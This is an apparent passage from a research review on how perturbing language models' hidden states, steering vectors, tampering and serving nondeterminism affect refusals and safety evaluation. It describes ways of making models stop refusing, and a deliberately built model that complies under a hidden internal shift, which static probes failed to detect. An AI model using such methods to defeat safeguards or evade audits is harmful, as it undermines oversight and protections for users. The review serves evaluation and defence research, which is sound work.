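Those networks were fully connected and had no attention, but the sharp boundaries between stable regions suggest a similar pattern in language models. A safe model needs such boundaries, since it should explain how to kill a Python process but not how to kill a person. A prompt near such a boundary would have a high sensitivity score even if the model handled it correctly.

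The choice of perturbation direction can reverse a comparison between models. In a hypothetical pair of models whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, model A stretches perturbations in one direction by a factor of 100 and leaves the others unchanged, while model B stretches every direction by a factor of 3. In the worst case, A is about 33 times as sensitive as B. For a typical random direction, A's factor is only about 1.9, compared with B's 3, so B appears more sensitive. If A's one sensitive direction controlled refusals, a test with random noise would probably miss it.

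Testing more directions helps, but it cannot establish an upper limit on how much the model could respond. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) acknowledges this about its own measure, the observed ratio of output change to input change. The paper also discusses another limitation of such ratios, which is that they do not separate internal changes that alter the model's answer from those that do not. For example, two perturbations can move the final hidden state equally far, one towards a synonym and the other from a refusal to a harmful answer.

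None of these experiments compared safety failures with normal behaviour, so their evidence on safety is descriptive. To connect sensitivity with jailbreaks or harmful fine-tuning, researchers would need to perturb the same layer and token by the same relative amount in each case, and compare failure-related directions with random directions and directions for unrelated concepts.

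## Perturbing hidden states to test safety behaviour

Since 2025, several teams have perturbed a model's hidden states while it processes a harmful request, then checked whether it still refuses. Each team found models that can be made to stop refusing this way, though the results depend heavily on the size and direction of the perturbation. There is much less evidence that these models are also the ones that fail in use.

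### Refusals under random noise

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, tested twelve open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They are a different team from the one that measured sink rates. For each of 100 harmful requests, they added random noise to the hidden state during generation, testing every layer one at a time. Another language model judged whether each reply was harmful.

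The paper scaled the noise to give its entries the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as the hidden state's entries. The squared length of a vector with d entries is d(μ² + σ²), so the noise was exactly as long as the hidden state. A random vector is usually almost perpendicular to the hidden state, so adding one of this length turns the state by about 45°. This is a large change, although the paper calls its perturbations minor.

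The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful reply from five of the chat models.

| Model | No noise | Noise at the most vulnerable layer | Noise at any one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12% | 47% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 43% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 42% | 92% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6% | 23% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 33% | 77% |

The last column counts a request as a failure if noise at even one layer produced a harmful reply, which gives a 28-layer model 28 chances to fail. If each layer independently had a 5% chance of failure, 76% of requests would count as failures. The same requests tended to fail at many layers, so the chances were not independent, but the column still overstates how easily refusals break. The judge also agreed with human labels on only 79% of a sample of replies, and its mistakes accumulate over many layers. The middle column depends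 on the random seed. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 42%, 56% and 65% with three seeds.

*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2025) found a much smaller effect in the same model. The researchers added random vectors at the middle layer and used 100 harmful requests that the model always refused without interference. With vectors 75% as long as the average hidden state, Llama 3.1 8B complied 4.6% of the time, averaged over 1,000 random directions. Perturbation size alone probably does not explain the difference, because even vectors twice as long as the average hidden state raised compliance only to 18% on a request for bomb-making instructions. The researchers did not pick the most vulnerable layer for each model. Human reviewers agreed with 94% of the judge's "harmful" labels.

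Gu and colleagues also tracked how likely the model was to give its original response y to a prompt x. They used the negative log-likelihood:

L(x, y) = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_t is the response's token at position t, and y_<t is everything before it. If a two-token response has a probability of 0.5 at each token, L is 1.4. If noise lowers both probabilities to 0.1, L rises to 4.6. Noise raised L in all four models shown, which Gu and colleagues interpret as a collapse of confidence in refusing. However, L also rises when a model switches to a differently worded refusal. The paper does not test whether the requests with the largest increases in L are the ones that get harmful replies, so it does not show that L predicts failure.

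The most vulnerable layer is also hard to identify. In the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B, it was layer 19 of 28 in one analysis and layer 14 in another.

### Whether safety breaks before general ability

Korznikov and colleagues provide the best evidence that a perturbation can stop a model refusing without doing it much general damage. The perturbation that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests 4.6% of the time lowered its accuracy on MMLU by less than 1%. The judge also counted nonsense as safe, so replies had to be coherent to count as harmful.

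In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) added noise at every layer instead of one. They increased the noise until replies changed noticeably but were still readable, and repeated each test twelve times. The share of harmful replies rose from 1% to 31% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 5% to 31% in Gemma 2B and from 2% to 16% in Gemma 2 27B. In Yi 1.5 6B, which already gave harmful replies to 30% of requests, the share rose only to 35%. The automatic judge may have mistaken some incoherent text for harmful text, although Shahani and Scheutz also checked replies by hand.

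They conclude that noise leaves step-by-step reasoning largely intact, because solutions to maths problems kept their overall structure. The accuracy results conflict with this conclusion. The table compares harmful replies from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with a reasoning model's maths results. The reasoning model was also built on Llama 3.1 8B, and its maths test had 15 competition problems. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise in each entry.

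| Noise level | Harmful replies, chat model | Problems solved, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 4.0 |
| 0.007 | 1.8% | 1.8 |
| 0.008 | 8.8% | 0.8 |
| 0.009 | 21.6% | 1.4 |

At a noise level of 0.007, the reasoning model lost more than half its accuracy, while the chat model's refusals barely changed. The comparison is rough because the two models had different training, and a maths solution can run to thousands of tokens, which gives noise more chances to cause an error. Still, whether safety breaks first seems to depend on which ability researchers compare it with, since a multiple-choice test may miss damage that a long calculation would reveal.

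Noise levels are also hard to compare between models. Gemma 2 27B needed about 100 times as much noise as Llama 3.1 8B, but Shahani and Scheutz did not scale the noise to the length of the hidden states. The difference may reflect longer hidden states rather than more robust refusals.

Qwen2.5 7B was an exception, since it went straight from refusing to producing incoherent text or nothing at all. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewarded harmless replies, made its safety training more robust. But Korznikov and colleagues used random vectors to make the same model comply 3.8% of the time, and Gu and colleagues also broke many of its refusals. The model may therefore be robust only to noise added at every layer.

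### The audit gap

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, asked whether two models that behave equally safely can differ in how easily an internal change breaks their refusals. Static tests observe a model's outputs or hidden states without changing them. The researchers define the audit gap as the difference between the safety that static tests can certify and the vulnerability that only an intervention reveals.

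To show that such a gap is possible, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned three small models to refuse harmful requests as usual, but to comply whenever a fixed vector shifted the hidden states at the middle layer. The vector was only 6% as long as a typical hidden state. They call these models dissociated.

They then searched for the most damaging perturbation of the same size at that layer, without using the fixed vector. The table gives results for each original model, followed by its dissociated version.

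| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, no perturbation | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| Harmful replies, optimized perturbation | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Harmful replies, random perturbation of the same size | 1% / 0% | 5% / 1% | 12% / 7% |
| Latent Vulnerability Score | 0.22 / 0.56 | 0.23 / 0.71 | 0.08 / 0.22 |
| Fine-tuning steps to reach 80% harmful replies | 20.0 / 13.3 | 11.7 / 5.0 | 18.3 / 5.0 |

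Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a harmful dataset that they had not used to create the dissociated models, so the faster loss of refusals was not just due to the models having seen the examples before. The random perturbations had very little effect, as we would expect from activation plateaus for such small changes.

The Latent Vulnerability Score measures how much safety a model loses relative to the size of a perturbation δ:

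LVS = max(0, S(y) − S(y′)) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001)

S is a separate model's rating of how harmless a reply is, and y and y′ are the replies before and after the perturbation. If the rating falls by 1.5 and δ has a length of 20, the score is about 0.49. Doubling the length of δ for the same fall in rating only lowers the score to about 0.40, so the score depends much more on the loss of safety than on the size of the perturbation. The score also depends on the length of the prompt and the scale of the model's activations, so Jiang and colleagues compare scores only between versions of the same model. A model that already gives harmful replies scores close to zero, because its rating can't fall much further.

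They also trained a probe on each original model to distinguish refusals from harmful replies. It worked almost perfectly on the dissociated model too, so it did not reveal the difference between the original and dissociated models. This is a weak test of static monitoring, because the probe read hidden states from the reply, where the text already shows whether the model is refusing.

Hidden states at the prompt's last token did reveal the difference. On a scale where the original model scored 0 and an openly harmful version scored 1, the dissociated models scored 0.98 or 0.99 at the middle layer, even on requests they refused. An auditor with a harmful version for comparison could therefore detect the problem without perturbing the model under test. Jiang and colleagues do not count this as a static test, because making the harmful version requires fine-tuning.

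The experiment shows that an audit gap can exist, but not that ordinary training produces one. Jiang and colleagues also tested four released safety-trained models on 60 harmful requests. Only Qwen2.5 7B was clearly more sensitive to a targeted perturbation than to a random one. Pushing its hidden states away from refusal led to harmful replies to 16 requests, compared with 8 when they were pushed equally far in a random direction. An optimized perturbation did not produce a clear difference.

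### Refusal directions as an alternative explanation

A refusal can be stable and still break under a perturbation. Researchers can estimate a refusal direction by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Moving a harmful request's hidden state in the opposite direction gives later layers a state more like that of a harmless request. Even a very stable model should then respond differently, just as it should when a user replaces "bomb" with "bread".

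In the dissociated version of Gemma, shifting hidden states by 6% of their typical length in the harmful direction raised compliance from 0% to 96%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. General sensitivity to disturbance would not produce this difference.

Steering vectors, which developers add to hidden states to change a model's style or behaviour, provide more evidence for this explanation. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested them on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Some vectors raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by up to 57%, while others lowered it by up to 50%. The effect correlated with how much the vector overlapped with the refusal direction. Generic instability would not explain why some vectors made jailbreaks less successful.

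In *Steering Externalities* (2026), steering a model to comply more with ordinary requests also moved its hidden states for harmful prompts towards those for harmless ones, and the model refused less often. Steering towards JSON output weakened refusals less.

The refusal direction cannot explain every result. Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with directions from a sparse autoencoder, most of which represented harmless concepts. Of 1,000 directions, 817 produced a harmful reply to at least one request, but the harmful ones they checked had almost no overlap with the refusal direction. Overall compliance was 4.6%, the same as with random directions.

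Random vectors may still act partly through directions with a specific meaning. When Korznikov and colleagues averaged random vectors that had broken a model's refusal of one request, the averaged vector was often much better than ordinary random vectors at breaking refusals of other requests. In Falcon3 7B, it raised compliance from 5.7% to 63.4%. Averaging cancels out the components that the vectors don't share, so the successful vectors probably shared one that helps break refusals. The method worked less well on Qwen2.5 32B.

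The direction of the perturbation also mattered in experiments by Gu and colleagues. At the most vulnerable layer of Llama 3.1 8B, perturbations computed from the text of a harmful reply produced harmful replies to 82% of requests, compared with 49% for perturbations computed from the text of a refusal and 41% for random noise. The random results are better evidence of general sensitivity to perturbation, while the gap between random and targeted results mostly measures how strongly the model responds to particular information.

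### Ordinary prompts and open weights

Someone who can only type prompts cannot apply these perturbations or the attacks on token embeddings described earlier. An internal test can therefore reveal a weakness without showing that any prompt can exploit it.

Jiang and colleagues checked this for the dissociated Llama model with an automated search for adversarial prompt endings, which succeeded on 13 of 25 harmful requests, compared with 4 of 25 for the original model. Simple jailbreak templates gave less consistent results. They worked on 5 of 15 requests for the dissociated Llama and none for the original, but the dissociated Gemma was slightly harder to jailbreak than its original. Because these models were built to have an internal weakness, the results do not show how often the same link occurs in ordinary models.

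Gu and colleagues combined noise with an automated prompt attack. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding noise raised the attack's success rate from 14% to 93%, which they present as evidence that the two methods reinforce each other. But noise alone achieved 92% on the same any-layer measure. In Llama 3.2 3B, the combination reached 86%, less than the 94% for noise alone. The comparison therefore does not show that perturbing a model makes it more vulnerable to prompt attacks.

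*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether vulnerability to perturbed hidden states predicts vulnerability to prompt attacks. They measured how much hazardous biology knowledge different attacks recovered from 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had been trained to unlearn it. Versions that were more vulnerable to perturbed hidden states also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks. This is better evidence than a test on a single model, because the prompt attacks played no part in the unlearning.

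The link was weaker for a separate prompt attack from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Pruning (removing some weights) and harmless fine-tuning still predicted that attack's success, but the paper does not report this for perturbed hidden states. The 65 versions were also closely related, since almost all were successive checkpoints from eight unlearning methods.

Che and colleagues tested jailbreaks on nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight of them with extra refusal training. They found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks, which alter weights or hidden states, and the success of ordinary jailbreak prompts. Tampering success did correlate well with the success of a jailbreak method that uses several turns of conversation. With only nine models, neither result is conclusive.

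Jiang and colleagues' released models give little reason to think that perturbations add much to simpler tests. Of the safety-trained models, Qwen2.5 7B responded most to perturbations, but a plain test of refusals would also have singled it out. Without perturbations, it gave harmful replies to 15% of direct requests, compared with 0–3% for the others.

Perturbation sensitivity also did not predict resistance to harmful fine-tuning across the three small original models. Qwen2.5 3B was by far the most sensitive to optimized perturbations, but on one dataset it took the longest to reach 80% harmful replies, at 25 steps compared with 10 for Gemma and about 17 for Llama. On the other dataset, Llama failed fastest. Three models from different families are too few to rule out a link between sensitivity and resistance, but the faster failure of the dissociated models is not evidence that such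 a link holds generally.

The threat is more direct with open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can change its hidden states. They can also fine-tune it, which is usually more effective. Che and colleagues found that the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 unlearned versions. A developer deciding whether to release weights would therefore learn more from a fine-tuning test than from a perturbation test alone. *TamperBench* (2026) provides standard versions of both fine-tuning and perturbation attacks.

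Some services also give users or developers limited control over hidden states. Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered a public interface for steering Llama 3.1 8B. Korznikov and colleagues found that strengthening the model's "brand identity" feature could make it write a scam email. A provider's own steering vector can also weaken refusals for everyone who uses the model, even if users cannot steer it themselves.

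### Training against internal perturbations

If sensitivity to perturbations causes safety failures, training a model to withstand perturbations should make it safer on ordinary prompts. Gu and colleagues tried one version of this training. They collected cases where noise had turned a safe reply into a harmful one, then trained models to give the original safe reply despite noise at the same layer. Finally, they averaged the new weights with the old ones to limit the loss of general ability.

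At the most vulnerable layer, harmful replies fell from 60% to 28% in Llama 3.2 3B, from 36% to 13% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 35% to 30% in Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on school maths problems fell by 1 to 4 percentage points. The improvement extended to layers that had not received noise in training.

The results show that this training reduces sensitivity to noise, but they do not show that the added noise caused the reduction. Gu and colleagues trained other models on the same safe replies without noise, but compared only the time and memory required, not safety. They also did not test the trained models on jailbreak prompts, so the experiment does not show whether lower sensitivity leads to safer behaviour in use.

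Che and colleagues ran a comparison that includes prompt attacks. They added latent adversarial training (LAT) to RMU, the unlearning method that pushes hidden states for hazardous text in a random direction. LAT searches for damaging perturbations during training and teaches the model to resist them. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25% and lower accuracy means more successful unlearning.

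| Version of Llama 3 8B | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Adding latent adversarial training (LAT) did not make the unlearning method RMU more robust. The best prompt attack recovered 7 percentage points with LAT and 8 without it, while the best tampering attack recovered 32 with LAT and 31 without it. The test covers one implementation and one kind of knowledge, so LAT might work better for refusals.

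Representation rerouting trains a model to change its hidden states when it processes harmful text. Models trained this way resisted prompt attacks well but not tampering. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, a released Llama 3 8B model with the same kind of training for refusals gave no harmful replies under any perturbation. Resistance to small internal changes and resistance to fine-tuning therefore seem to be different properties. TAR, which trains models to withstand fine-tuning, resisted tampering best but left the model barely able to write fluently.

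Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data may offer broader protection than stabilizing hidden states afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted perturbations about as well as models trained with both representation rerouting and LAT, and withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject. They still failed when attackers combined fine-tuning with relevant documents in the prompt. They are probably robust because they never learned the material, since their training did not specifically target the stability of their hidden states.

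## Divergence between nearly identical runs

Run divergence is the distance between two runs of one model that start almost identically. The starting difference can be a tiny change that researchers add to the prompt's embeddings or a rounding error from ordinary use. The two runs usually produce the same text until they differ at one token, then quickly diverge. This happens in models that are working normally and only occasionally changes whether a model refuses.

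### Comparing two runs token by token

Jaca and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small 28-layer model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They gave it open-ended prompts, such as a request to review propulsion systems for interstellar travel. For the second run, they added a random perturbation of total length r between 0.00025 and 0.0005 to the prompt's embeddings. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, so sampling could not cause any differences between the runs.

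The cosine distance between the two runs' final-layer hidden states was calculated at each generated token, giving a curve of distance over the course of the reply. Single-token distances were noisy, so windows of 16 tokens were usually compared instead.

In a separate experiment, they tracked a perturbation through the layers during a single forward pass. It grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last few. In the middle layers, its size was proportional to its initial size, r, raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. Doubling the initial perturbation therefore almost exactly doubled its size in those layers, as a Jacobian predicts for small changes. Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, gave similar results across layers, but the comparisons across tokens cover only the DeepSeek model.

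The proportional relationship broke down for the smallest perturbations because the model stored numbers with only 16 bits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 16-bit values are about 0.00049 apart, and smaller differences are lost in rounding. The run comparisons used perturbations with a total length r of 0.00035 or 0.0004. This length is not directly comparable to the spacing, which applies to single entries in later layers, but rounding error may have caused part of the difference between the runs.

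### How one token separates the runs

In about 90% of pairs, both runs produced the same tokens at first, and the distance between their hidden states stayed small or shrank. Then they produced different tokens at one step, and the distance jumped.

A near tie between two tokens can produce such a jump. Suppose the two leading tokens have logits of 5.00 and 4.98 in the first run, which gives them probabilities of 50.5% and 49.5% if we ignore all other tokens. In the second run, the perturbation changes the logits to 4.99 and 5.00, and the probabilities to 49.75% and 50.25%. The first token's probability has fallen by less than one percentage point, but greedy decoding now picks the other token.

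More generally, if g is the gap between the top two logits in the first run and δ is the change in that gap, the order reverses when

g + δ < 0

Here g is 0.02 and δ is −0.03. If the gap g were 2, the same δ would leave the first token's probability at about 88%, and both runs would continue with the same text.

After the split, each run takes its own token as input. The inputs now differ by a whole token, so the size of the jump mostly reflects the different text rather than growth of the original perturbation.

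### Why first-divergence time is the better statistic

Studies of chaotic systems often fit an exponential curve to the distance between two runs:

d(t) ≈ d(0) e^(λt)

where λ is the growth rate. Jaca and colleagues found that this curve generally fitted their data poorly. Suppose that the distance stays at 0.001 and jumps to 0.5 at token 40. The average growth rate from the first token to the jump is ln(500)/39, or about 0.16 per token. If the same jump happens at token 400, the rate is about 0.016, and if the measurement stops just before the jump, it is zero. The fitted rate therefore depends mainly on when the jump occurs and which tokens the researcher includes.

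Jaca and colleagues recommend the first-divergence time, the number of generated tokens until the two runs first choose different ones. It measures timing directly and does not depend on a choice of distance measure. Some pairs do not diverge before the reply ends. Researchers need to report these too, because averaging only the pairs that diverge would make divergence look faster than it is.

They also used this statistic to test how the perturbation travels from the prompt to later tokens, by restricting each token's attention to a window of recent tokens. When tokens could attend only to themselves, the runs never diverged. With very small windows, the runs diverged almost immediately. With medium windows, the perturbed prompt moved out of range before any token changed, so the runs stayed identical. With large windows, the prompt stayed in range and the runs diverged later. This is interventional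 evidence that attention carries the perturbation forward, although a very small window also disrupts the model in other ways.

### Rounding error in ordinary use

Two runs can also diverge without an added perturbation. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, a computer typically evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and their software often changes the order of addition with the batch size. The same prompt can therefore get a different reply when the server is busier. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes varying batch size as the largest source of this nondeterminism.

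In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab gave Alibaba's Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the researchers used the same order of addition for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

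These counts show why comparing one pair of runs is not enough. Two replies picked at random had about a 1.6% chance of diverging at token 103, but at least 92% of pairs differed somewhere in their 1,000 tokens, because the most common reply appeared only 78 times.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured how close the top two logits have to be for batching to change a model's top token. Qwen2.5-0.5B processed fixed passages, first alone and then in a batch of 32, for a total of 32,640 steps compared. The top token changed at 62 steps, or 0.19%, while running the passages alone a second time changed nothing. At all 62 steps, the gap between the top two logits was below 0.05, which was true of only 4.3% of steps overall.

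They then repeated the test on another type of chip with three number formats. The table shows the typical change in the gap and the number of steps at which the top choice changed.

| Number format | Typical change in gap | Changed choices |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.000012 | 0 |
| 16-bit (float16) | 0.0105 | 45 |
| 16-bit with fewer digits of precision (bfloat16) | 0.0837 | 320 |

The effect can also disappear at some input lengths. In an instruction-tuned version of the model, batching changed the gap at about half the steps for 256-token inputs, but at none for 512-token inputs. A researcher who tested only the longer inputs would wrongly conclude that the model was deterministic.

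Rare changes add up over a long reply. After fine-tuning on school maths problems, the model changed its choice at 197 of about 30,000 steps, or 0.66%. If these changes were independent, an average reply of 119 tokens would have a

1 − (1 − 0.0066)¹¹⁹ ≈ 54%

chance of containing at least one. In fact, 53.8% of replies diverged. First-divergence times are therefore comparable only when researchers follow runs for a similar number of tokens.

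The two researchers also fine-tuned a version with a penalty on small gaps. Its divergence rate was 38.1%, which supports the view that near ties cause the splits. But its accuracy was 33.1%, compared with 35.9% without the penalty.

### Whether this is chaos

Jaca and colleagues interpret their results as signs of chaos. The runs separate after a tiny change but remain bounded. Plots of when a run returns close to its earlier hidden states resemble those of the Lorenz system, a classic example of chaos. The final-layer states also seem to occupy far fewer than the 1,536 available dimensions. Jaca and colleagues argue that sudden jumps are normal in chaotic systems with discrete states. They treat their measures as tools for comparison rather than precise quantities.

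The poor exponential fits count against this interpretation, because exponential growth of small differences is a defining feature of chaos. Another difficulty is that the context keeps growing, so, as Farid notes, claims about loops or attractors can apply only to its most recent tokens.

Varying the size of the perturbation would help to settle the question. If differences grow exponentially, the time to reach a fixed distance is

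t = (1/λ) ln(threshold / r)

If the difference between runs grows exponentially at a rate of λ = 0.1 per token, a perturbation one tenth as large would delay the split by ln(10)/0.1, or about 23 tokens. If the split instead depends on meeting a near tie, the same reduction would make ties close enough to flip about ten times rarer, so the typical wait would grow about tenfold, for example from 100 tokens to 1,000.

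The results for the two 16-bit formats fit the near-tie account. The typical change in the gap was about 8 times as large in bfloat16 as in float16, and 7.1 times as many choices changed. This is only indirect evidence, because the test used fixed passages and did not follow differences through a generated reply. Until someone runs a test that does, "sensitivity at near ties" describes the behaviour better than "chaos".

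### Changed wording and changed decisions

How often one of two nearly identical runs refuses a request while the other complies is a more useful safety measure than first-divergence time. Two runs can refuse the same request in different words, so a short first-divergence time does not mean that a model's safeguards are unreliable.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts five times each with greedy decoding. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text all five times for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 17.6%. Another language model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label varied across the five runs for 5.1% of prompts with Llama and 9.2% with Qwen. Most changes in wording therefore did not change the label.

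Even these figures overstate the number of changed decisions. Of Qwen's 81 prompts with differing labels, at least 9 had five identical replies, so the judge must have labeled the same text differently. Random sampling had a larger effect than rounding. At a temperature of 1, which samples from the model's unmodified probabilities, the share of prompts with differing labels rose to 23.6% for Llama and 22.8% for Qwen. Results were by far the least consistent for requests for copyrighted material, perhaps because it is less clear whether a model should refuse them.

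*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested batching more directly. In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, batching changed 0.51% of an automatic scorer's labels on safety prompts and 0.14% on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be genuine. The rest were scoring errors, such as reworded refusals counted as changes. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%.

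Across 15 models, flip rates under automatic scoring ranged from 0% to 2.39%, with 159 flips towards refusal and 81 towards compliance. But in a separate experiment that varied which other requests shared the batch, 28 of 31 flips made the reply less safe. The results therefore do not show that batching consistently shifts replies in one direction.

To test the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose labels had changed before. With ordinary software, 22 labels changed again, but none changed when the order of addition was fixed. This is interventional evidence that rounding differences can change safety labels, although those labels also covered answers to questions about social bias. The prompts were already known to be unstable, so the 22 changes can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

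The study also found some evidence that run divergence is associated with safety, as models whose text changed more often under batching had more safety flips (correlation 0.91). Part of this link is unavoidable, since a safety label can change only if the text changes.

Neither study recorded hidden states, so it is unknown whether the distance between two runs' hidden states before they split predicts a flip. To be useful, that distance would have to predict flips better than the gap between the top two logits, which requires only one run. The first few tokens may matter most, because a model that has begun "I can't help with that" is unlikely to comply later.

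### The "hot mess" study

Researchers can also study inconsistent behaviour by sampling many answers to the same question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, asked whether models fail by making the same mistake repeatedly or by making different ones. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. A value of 0 means the model always makes the same mistake, and a value of 1 means its errors are entirely inconsistent.

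Suppose a model writes a program 30 times and passes a given test 24 times. Its error is 0.2, its squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04, and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so its incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8. If it passes 6 times instead, the error is 0.8, the squared bias is 0.64, and the variance is again 0.16, so the incoherence is 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.2. For a single test, incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model can become more accurate and more "incoherent" at the same time.

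The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 answers per question. The tasks included science questions, 500 programming problems and questions about AI risk. Incoherence rose on all of them as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually require more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same science question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent but about equally accurate, so question difficulty or the link with pass rates is unlikely to explain the whole result.

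Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several answers divided the variance by the number of answers, so averaging 32 left about 3% of the original variance.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on difficult tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts their measurements but rejects this conclusion. Kinne argues that consistent outputs are not the same as coherent behaviour, and that a model could drift steadily away from reality while passing the usual checks. Kinne founded a company that develops a method for detecting such drift, so has a commercial interest in the argument.

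The framework would count steady drift as bias if researchers knew the correct answers, but it cannot detect drift in open-ended work where they do not. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they need well-defined targets. The ratio also does not measure how often a model fails or how much harm it does, so a rare but consistent failure could still be the most dangerous.

The study does not measure hidden states or test what causes the inconsistency, so its results are not evidence that unstable representations cause failures. For open-ended answers, it uses vectors from a separate text-embedding model, which represent the finished text rather than the original model's internal computation. Longer reasoning also creates more points where the tokens in two runs can differ, which could increase the variance even if the hidden states were no more sensitive.

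## Hidden-state paths on harmful prompts

Path separation is the difference between the hidden-state paths of two classes of input, such as harmful and harmless prompts. Unlike run divergence, it compares prompts with different text, so it can occur without instability. A model that recognized harmful requests perfectly would show strong path separation even if small changes to a prompt barely changed the path. Recent studies use paths to detect harmful prompts, predict which jailbreaks succeed and rank models by safety. Paths often work better than a single hidden state, mainly because they combine information from many tokens or layers. There is much less evidence that the movement from one state to the next matters.

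### How to build and summarize a path

A path is an ordered list of hidden states. A layer path follows one token, usually the last in the prompt, through the model's layers. A token path stays at one layer and follows the prompt from token to token. In a long conversation, researchers can also build a path by taking one state just before each of the model's replies.

A layer path in Llama 3.1 8B contains 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, so researchers reduce it to a few summary measures. The displacement is the difference between two successive states. A turning angle is the angle between a displacement and another direction, often that of the previous displacement. A projection is the dot product of a state with a unit vector, which gives the state's position along that vector's direction.

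Suppose a path has three states, (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1). Both steps have length 1, and the path turns 90° between them. The projections on the second axis are 0, 0 and 1. If that axis represented harmfulness, the projections would show that only the second step moved towards harm, which the step lengths would not show.

### N-GLARE's turning angles

Developers usually compare the safety of models by attacking them and having another model judge their replies. *N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes feeding each model prewritten conversations and reading its hidden states, without generating replies.

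The method uses four kinds of conversation. Ordinary conversations provide a baseline, jailbreaks build up to a harmful request over several turns, and plain queries make the request directly. Ideal refusals keep the user's side of the jailbreak but replace the assistant's replies with a fixed refusal. Just before each reply, the method records the last token's hidden state at every layer, then averages the states separately over the lower, middle and upper layers to get three paths per conversation.

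N-GLARE then finds the main directions in which hidden states vary during ordinary conversations. The part of a hidden state h that these directions cannot reproduce is r(h). The turning angle compares each step with this leftover part:

θ(t) = arccos( Δh(t) · r(h(t)) / (‖Δh(t)‖ ‖r(h(t))‖) )

where Δh(t) = h(t+1) − h(t). An angle below 90° means that the step moves further away from ordinary conversations. Unlike most turning angles, this one does not compare a step with the previous step.

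The method compares two kinds of conversation by dividing each path into slices, based on the share of its length already covered. In each slice, it calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of angles. This divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and highest when they do not overlap. Adding the divergences across slices and averaging over the three layer groups gives the Jensen–Shannon separability (JSS).

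The final safety score is the average of two ratios. The first is the JSS between jailbreaks and ordinary conversations divided by the JSS between plain queries and ordinary conversations. The second is the lowest separation between jailbreaks and ideal refusals across all slices divided by the highest, so it is large when the separation lasts throughout the conversation.

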